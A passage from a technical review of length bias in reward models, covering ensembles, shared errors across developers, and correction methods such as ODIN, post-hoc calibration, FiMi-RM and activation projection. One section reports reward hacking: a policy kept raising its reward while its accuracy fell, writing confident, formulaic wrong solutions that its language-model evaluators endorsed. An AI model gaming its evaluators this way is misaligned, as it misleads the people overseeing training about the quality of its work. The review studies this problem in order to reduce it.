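Each percentage is a share of 120 problems, so the mean selected a correct attempt on 12 problems and each of the three rules below it did so on 13. A difference of one problem is too small to justify preferring a rule, and no rule differed reliably from the mean. The mean of five reward models chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

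This is a weak test of ensembles because the answer generator was small. Only 3% of its attempts were correct, and for most problems all 32 attempts were wrong, so no selection rule could have found a correct one. A perfect selector would have succeeded on about 37% of the test problems. With a better generator, the ensemble might show a larger gain or none. The ensemble did clearly reduce how far the chosen attempt's score exceeded its quality, as expected from the calculation with normally distributed errors.

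Best-of-32 with a fixed generator optimizes only mildly against the evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a harder test, again on GSM8K. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, and four language models received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the average logarithm of the probability they assigned to "Yes". Three evaluators were fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, and the fourth was the policy itself, which changed during training.

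This rule is stricter than averaging the probabilities. Suppose three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%. The solution's average probability is 75%, but its average log probability is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 of a solution that all four give 50%. A policy would therefore gain little by fooling some evaluators if another firmly rejected its solutions.

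Even so, accuracy eventually fell while the reward kept rising, and the policy returned to formulaic, wrong solutions that most of the evaluators endorsed. In an earlier run, where the policy was its own only evaluator, such solutions repeated the final answer excessively or called it the only logical conclusion. In that setting, showing the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it on 1% prevented most of the decline.

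This is the most direct evidence that a policy can exploit a weakness shared by models from several companies. However, the evaluators were small (3 to 12 billion parameters), and at least two were base models without instruction training. They may all tend to answer "Yes" when a text sounds confident. Stronger judges, or reward models trained on human comparisons, might have taken longer to exploit. The policy was also one of the four evaluators, though in runs with a single evaluator, updating the evaluator with the policy or keeping it fixed made little difference.

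### From general errors to length errors

None of these results measures the length error that evaluators from different developers share. An effective number of two judges describes the average over all kinds of error, so the correlation of 0.39 behind it could come entirely from a shared preference for length or have nothing to do with length.

Kohli's results show that judges from seven companies can share simple biases. On RewardBench, all nine judges tended to favour the first answer, although their instructions warned against it and the order was random. On MNLI, people had labelled only 16.5% of items as contradictions, but about half of the errors on items that every judge got wrong came from seeing a contradiction where people had not. Presenting each pair in both orders can cancel a preference for the first answer, but not a preference for the longer one, because an answer keeps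 its length in either position.

The experiment with four evaluators has no comparison of length either, but a related run with the policy as its own evaluator does. Adding a second question, about whether the solution had between 200 and 500 characters, nearly halved the average length with no significant loss of accuracy. About half of the text was apparently unnecessary for a correct answer, and evaluating only correctness had created no strong incentive to remove it. The evaluator's scores may have been unaffected by length rather than higher for longer solutions.

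Tests that vary length directly are more informative than an overall correlation. Fein and colleagues' results suggest that the length errors of reward models from different developers may partly cancel in arithmetic but not in chat. Three of the five reward models available to Afrin and Shihab were DeBERTa models from the same project as the one that favoured padded answers in Fein and colleagues' test. Afrin and Shihab's panel may well have rewarded padding too, but they did not measure whether it did.

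### Likely causes

A shared base model is the most obvious reason for models to make similar errors, but models without one also make them. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data, when two models were both wrong, they agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. Models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. By this estimate, their agreement above chance was roughly two thirds as high as for models that shared both.

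Models from different companies can also be related in ways that the company names don't show. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Reward models often have names that show a common origin. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B come from different developers, but both start from Meta's Llama, so an ensemble of the two is less varied than it looks.

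Preference data is a second likely cause of shared errors, and probably the most important one for length. When Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons, more data made the two more alike. Different developers often draw on the same public datasets. Even separate datasets may produce the same bias if the labellers in each tend to choose longer answers, as they seem to in the 14 datasets Hu and colleagues examined.

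A reward model's accuracy is usually its agreement with labels, so two models that become more accurate can both reproduce more of the labellers' mistakes. Their errors, judged against true quality, then become more alike. This is one way the trend with accuracy could arise in reward models, but no study covered here tests it for length.

Training methods may also contribute. Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased with accuracy more strongly among instruction-tuned models than among base models. They also examined Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer architecture of most language models, and concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors more varied. Their data are correlational, and they note that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable. In a small experiment by Kohli, asking all nine judges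 to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation of their errors on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

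## Experiments that correct the length error directly

Averaging reward models keeps any length error they share, and mixing models from different developers does not reliably cancel it. Several groups have instead tried to remove the error from the reward model itself. Some separate length from quality during training, and others correct the model after training. Longer answers are often better, so a good correction has to remove only the part of the length preference that quality does not justify.

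### Separating length from quality during training

In 2023, Shen and colleagues trained two reward models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a smaller one with 560 million that was intended to learn the length preference. They combined the two as a product of experts, which multiplies the models' preference probabilities and in effect adds their scores. After training, they discarded the small model and optimised the policy against the main one alone.

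A small model that learns the length bias can keep the main model from learning it. In Bradley-Terry training, each pair pushes the scores toward the preferred answer with a strength equal to the probability that the combined model still gives to the rejected one. Suppose the longer answer wins 60 of 100 pairs, and the small model has learned to give it an advantage of 0.41, which predicts that share. The 60 pairs that the longer answer won each push toward length with a strength of 0.4, and the 40 that it lost each push against it with a strength of 0.6. Both sides total 24 and cancel, so the main model gains nothing by learning about length. The same is true of anything else the small model learns, including easy signs of quality, so the small model should learn little besides length.

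Shen and colleagues tried to ensure this by giving the small model a higher learning rate and adding random noise to its representations of the words, which blurs their meaning but leaves the length intact. (The paper describes the learning rate as typically three times the main model's, but the settings it lists differ only by a factor of 1.6.) The small model evidently learned to reward length, since a policy trained against it alone wrote answers about as long as those of a policy trained against an ordinary reward model (684 against 689, in units the paper does not state).

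In the same setup, the starting policy's answers averaged 513 in length, and training against the main model raised this to 586. The correction therefore prevented almost 60% of the growth. Human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time, counting ties as half. Raters often favour longer answers, so this win for shorter ones is fairly convincing. But the correction only partly removed the length correlation, which fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15 in three setups. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not eliminate the bias.

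Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, achieved the separation within a single reward model. They gave it two scoring layers, or heads, that read the same internal representation of an answer. One head outputs a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. During training, their sum has to predict the human choices, and two further terms push the heads apart:

loss = ranking loss + λ_L · (|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)) + λ_O · |w_Q · w_L|

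The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to r_Q + r_L. The correlation ρ is computed over the answers in a training batch, and the middle term pulls the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. The last term makes the heads' weight vectors, w_Q and w_L, perpendicular so that they use different features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms, so the researchers normalise the weights to rule this out. Reinforcement learning then uses only r_Q.

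They trained ODIN on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant project. The quality score's correlation with length on test data was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of the test pairs, so splitting the pairs by length is more informative:

| Reward model | Correct when people preferred the longer answer | Correct when people preferred the shorter answer |
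|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN still misranked most pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. These figures imply that it picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for the human labellers.

The correlation between length and score can be near zero even when longer answers to the same prompt score higher, because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 150 words and score 1 and 2, while two answers to another prompt have 300 and 350 words and score 0.75 and 1.75. Across the four answers, length and score have a correlation of zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. A correction that only removes the pooled correlation may therefore do little to reduce length bias in best-of-n, which compares answers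 to the same prompt.

Even so, the policies improved. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge policies from many training runs and compared the best results at each average answer length. The ODIN policies did better at every length from 210 tokens up, even though the policies trained with an ordinary reward model were helped by length penalties, capped rewards and a larger search for good settings. Eight students also compared answers from policies with similar average lengths and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths tested, by a wider margin at the longer ones.

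### Subtracting the score expected at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, left the reward model unchanged and corrected its scores afterwards. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they take a large set of scored answers and work out m(ℓ), the average score of answers with a length of about ℓ. Then

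calibrated score = r(x, y) − m(length of y)

Locally weighted regression estimates m. For each length, it fits a straight line to the scores of answers with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The procedure needs no labels or training, and it calibrates 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

The correction's main assumption is that true quality does not depend on length on average, so any rise in the average score with length counts as bias. The table shows the consequences for three answers to one prompt, using invented scores. Suppose the average score is 0.4 for answers of 50 words and 1.2 for answers of 200 words.

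| Answer | Words | Original score | Full subtraction | 62.5% of the average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 200 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Complete | 200 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The original scores rank the padded answer above the concise one. Full subtraction correctly reverses this, but it also puts the complete answer below the concise one. Suppose 0.5 of the 0.8-point difference between the two averages is bias, and the other 0.3 exists because longer answers usually contain more of what users want. Full subtraction removes this deserved credit along with the bias. Subtracting 62.5% of each average removes only the bias, and the complete answer comes first again.

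Huang and colleagues provide such a setting, a constant that multiplies m. The scores do not show what its value should be, because they would be the same if all 0.8 points were bias. Calibration also cannot change the 0.3-point gap between the padded answer and the complete one, whatever the constant, because the two have the same length.

On RewardBench, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models from 2024 or earlier by an average of 2.93 percentage points. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character raised it by 2.18 points, and combining the two methods raised it by 3.11. Some of these gains may come from favouring short answers rather than judging quality better, because always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on this benchmark. The average gain was largest, at 3.14 points, when Huang and colleagues subtracted 1.4 times the estimated bias, which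 overcorrects and favours short answers.

Huang and colleagues also used calibrated scores for training. A language model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, and they used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each instruction as a preference pair for DPO. The table shows two of their four combinations. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge and a regression adjusts for its preference for longer answers.

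| | Before DPO | Original scores | Length penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, adjusted win rate | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, characters per answer | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,989 | 1,867 |
| Gemma-2-9B, adjusted win rate | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, characters per answer | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,426 | 1,780 |

For Llama, the simple penalty did nearly as well as calibration. But the right penalty size depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which differs between models. Calibration adapts to that scale automatically.

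Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, built a similar correction into training. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

- They train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
- A small neural network receives only the length of each answer and learns to produce numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
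- The two models then take turns, eight training steps each. The reward model learns to predict human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's output, and the small network looks for whatever length effect remains.

The small network can learn the curved relationship between length and score. The score rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones.

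If the scores have no correlation with any function of length, the average score is the same at every length. FiMi-RM therefore aims for the same result as full calibration and depends on the same assumption about quality. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that length has a linear effect, but locally weighted regression can also fit a curve. Using reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B, they compared FiMi-RM with a length penalty and ODIN, but not with locally weighted regression. In their test data, people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The last column is calculated from that share and the two accuracies.

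| Reward model | Correct when people preferred the longer answer | Correct when people preferred the shorter answer | Correct overall | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 63% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 57% |

FiMi-RM picked the longer answer about as often as people did, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. With best-of-8, its selected answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 148 for the ordinary reward model, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6%. ODIN's selected answers averaged 115 tokens, with a length-adjusted win rate of 71.4%.

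### Removing a direction from the activations

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, its hidden state h, and the scoring layer turns this list into a score. Fein and colleagues looked for the direction in which hidden states move when an answer gets wordier. They took correct solutions to arithmetic problems, each in a concise and a padded version, and computed

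p = average h of the padded solutions − average h of the concise solutions

scaled to a length of one. They then removed that direction from the hidden state of every answer before it reached the scoring layer:

h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

p · h measures how far the hidden state extends along p, and α = 1 removes that component completely. If p · h is 2 and the scoring layer adds 0.4 points per unit, the projection lowers the score by 0.8. If the scoring layer subtracts 0.4 points per unit, the projection raises the score by 0.8. The same operation can therefore correct reward models that score wordy answers too high and those that score them too low.

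Fein and colleagues tested this on the five reward models from their arithmetic experiment. The gap in the table is the accuracy when the correct answer is padded minus the accuracy when it is concise.

| Reward model | Padded answer, before | Padded answer, after | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% | 46.6% | +34.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% | 69.8% | −7.5 | −5.5 |
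| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% | 75.9% | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% | 81.4% | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% | 75.5% | −25.0 | −6.4 |

The projection closed most of the gap for four of the five models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change was not statistically significant. Accuracy on concise answers changed by no more than a point for the newer models. After the projection, DeBERTa scored slightly below chance on both versions, so removing its length preference left it with almost no ability to recognise correct arithmetic.

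Average accuracy on the broader benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call the lower score non-inferior, but their test allowed a loss of up to five points. DeBERTa lost 2.2 points and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9, while the two larger Skywork models lost nothing.

Fein and colleagues also tested best-of-64 on AlpacaEval instructions, but they derived a new direction from 293 AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from arithmetic. The average absolute correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. The projection beat the calibration method of Huang and colleagues on both measures. This is consistent with the weakness of pooled corrections, because calibration estimates one curve from answers to many prompts, while p comes from pairs of answers to the same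 question.

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same algebra but did not test a correction for length. They edit the weights w of the scoring layer:

w_new = w − α · P · w

P projects onto several directions at once, each derived from pairs in which the reward model preferred a flawed answer to a good one. For a linear scoring layer and a single direction, editing w gives exactly the same scores as editing h, but the methods differ in the examples they use. The flaws include invented authority, missing steps in an argument and missing caveats. Liu and colleagues derived the directions from legal and policy pairs in which the flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the good ones.

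In a side analysis more closely related to length, Liu and colleagues contrasted the hidden states of the longest and shortest good answers and called the result a style direction. Removing it alone lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full set of directions raised it by 16.7. This result is weak evidence about length bias, because removing a length preference should hardly affect accuracy on pairs of equal length.

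HARVE also improved results on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Averaging the paper's results for eight reward models gives a rise from 56.4% to 61.7%, but the introduction gives a gain of only 2.4 points. Nearly half of the calculated rise came from one model. The pairs differ in formatting as well as length, and the researchers considered RM-Bench results when they chose α. They did not train a policy against the edited reward models.

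### Overcorrection

A length correction goes too far when it lowers scores that long answers deserved, and FiMi-RM may have done this to some extent. Among pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, its accuracy fell by 7.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 11.8 with Gemma-2-9B. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the loss of a shortcut, because a model that always picks the longer answer gets all of these pairs right without understanding them. But some of those longer answers were presumably better, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many of the new errors involve them. Zhao and colleagues also doubt that human preferences are completely independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

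Curating the training data carries the same risk and may be why the newer reward models penalise padded arithmetic. The projection improved AllenAI-Llama-8B's result on padded solutions by 19 points, which means that much of the model's penalty lay along a single direction that developers can remove without retraining.

A correction that suits one kind of task can also be wrong for another. Fein and colleagues used a direction derived from arithmetic to offset a penalty for wordiness in Skywork-Llama-8B. On RewardBench 2, where this model's scores already rose with length, removing the same direction increased the rank correlation between score and length from 0.27 to 0.31. Calibration with a single curve has a similar problem, because it subtracts the same amount from a 300-word answer whether the user asked for a capital city or for an explanation of a tax rule. Huang and colleagues note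 that their assumption fails for prompts that all ask for concise answers. Zhao and colleagues mention a method by Bu and colleagues that adapts the correction to the prompt, which seems better if the method analyses prompts reliably.

### Judges that may favour length

GPT-4 judged most of the policies in these experiments, and it tends to favour long answers, so raw win rates probably understate the benefit of a correction that shortens answers. Length-adjusted win rates can overstate it. They correct for the judge's preference for length as if it were bias, much as calibration corrects for the reward model's. If longer answers were preferred partly because they were better, both corrections remove some of that real advantage, so high adjusted win rates are weaker evidence for calibrated rewards than they seem.

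The most convincing results are gains made despite the judge's bias toward longer answers. With Qwen2.5-7B and DPO, FiMi-RM cut answers from 254 to 174 tokens, and the raw win rate still rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. Chen and colleagues compared policies of equal average length, which also limits the effect of the judge's bias, though individual answers can still differ in length.

Huang and colleagues had eight reward models rank the chatbots on AlpacaEval and compared the results with rankings from Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes. Calibration brought all eight models' rankings closer to Arena's length-adjusted ranking from August 2024, but only six closer to the ranking from unadjusted votes. In the other two cases, the reward models may have shared a bias with the voters, or calibration may have removed credit for detail that the voters valued.

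### Averaging corrected reward models

None of these experiments averaged several corrected reward models. The product of experts combines two models, but only to separate length from quality, and the policy is optimised against one of them. In principle, correction and averaging should complement each other, because they remove different errors. In the earlier example, each member has an error variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from a shared length preference and 0.7 from independent errors. Averaging five members reduces the variance to 0.44. A perfect length correction of a single member reduces it to 0.70, and doing both reduces it to 0.14.

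Real corrections leave some of the length bias, and how much they leave determines whether averaging helps. The table returns to the concise answer of quality 1.0 and the padded one of quality 0.6, with the same random scoring errors as before. It shows the probability that the padded answer wins as a correction shrinks the length bonus that every member gives that answer.

| Members | Bonus of 0.8, uncorrected | Bonus reduced to 0.6 | Bonus reduced to 0.2 |
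|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Adding members helps only once the correction brings the bonus below 0.4, the difference in quality.

The corrections can also introduce a shared error. If longer answers should score 0.3 points higher on average, full calibration makes every member underrate them by that amount, and averaging the members cannot remove the error. In the invented calibration example, the concise answer beat the complete one by 0.1 points after full subtraction, although the complete answer was better. An ensemble of calibrated members would make that mistake more consistently than a single calibrated model.

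If the ensemble uses the mean, developers could calibrate once, after averaging. Subtracting the average score at each length gives the same result before or after the members are combined, except for the effect of the steps that reduce the weight of outliers. If the ensemble uses the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation, they should calibrate each member first, because both rules penalise long answers when length affects the members' scores differently. Calibrating each member removes these differences, so those that remain are more likely to concern the content.

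### Evidence from outside the scores

Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot determine how much of a length preference is undeserved, so developers need other evidence to set the strength of a correction. They could use human comparisons. In the calibration example, answers of 200 words scored 0.8 points higher on average than answers of 50 words. Suppose careful readers compare typical answers of both lengths and choose the longer one 57% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a quality difference of log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.3 points. The remaining 0.5 points are bias, so the developer should subtract 62.5% of the estimated length effect instead of all of it.

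This works only if the readers judge the content. Hurried readers who treat length as a sign of quality might choose the longer answer 69% of the time, which would make the entire 0.8 points look justified. To check for this, researchers could show readers a plain answer and a padded version with the same information. Comparisons between answers of equal length show whether a corrected reward model still ranks better answers higher, but not how much extra reward a longer answer should get.

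In the best-of-64 test on arithmetic, Fein and colleagues could count how often the chosen solution was correct, so the readers' bias did not affect the results. The projection reduced the average absolute length correlation within a prompt from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing nearly all of the length correlation therefore did not harm accuracy on average, but it improved it only slightly. The test also doesn't measure how much detail users want in advice or explanations, where a preference for length is harder to distinguish from a preference for useful content.
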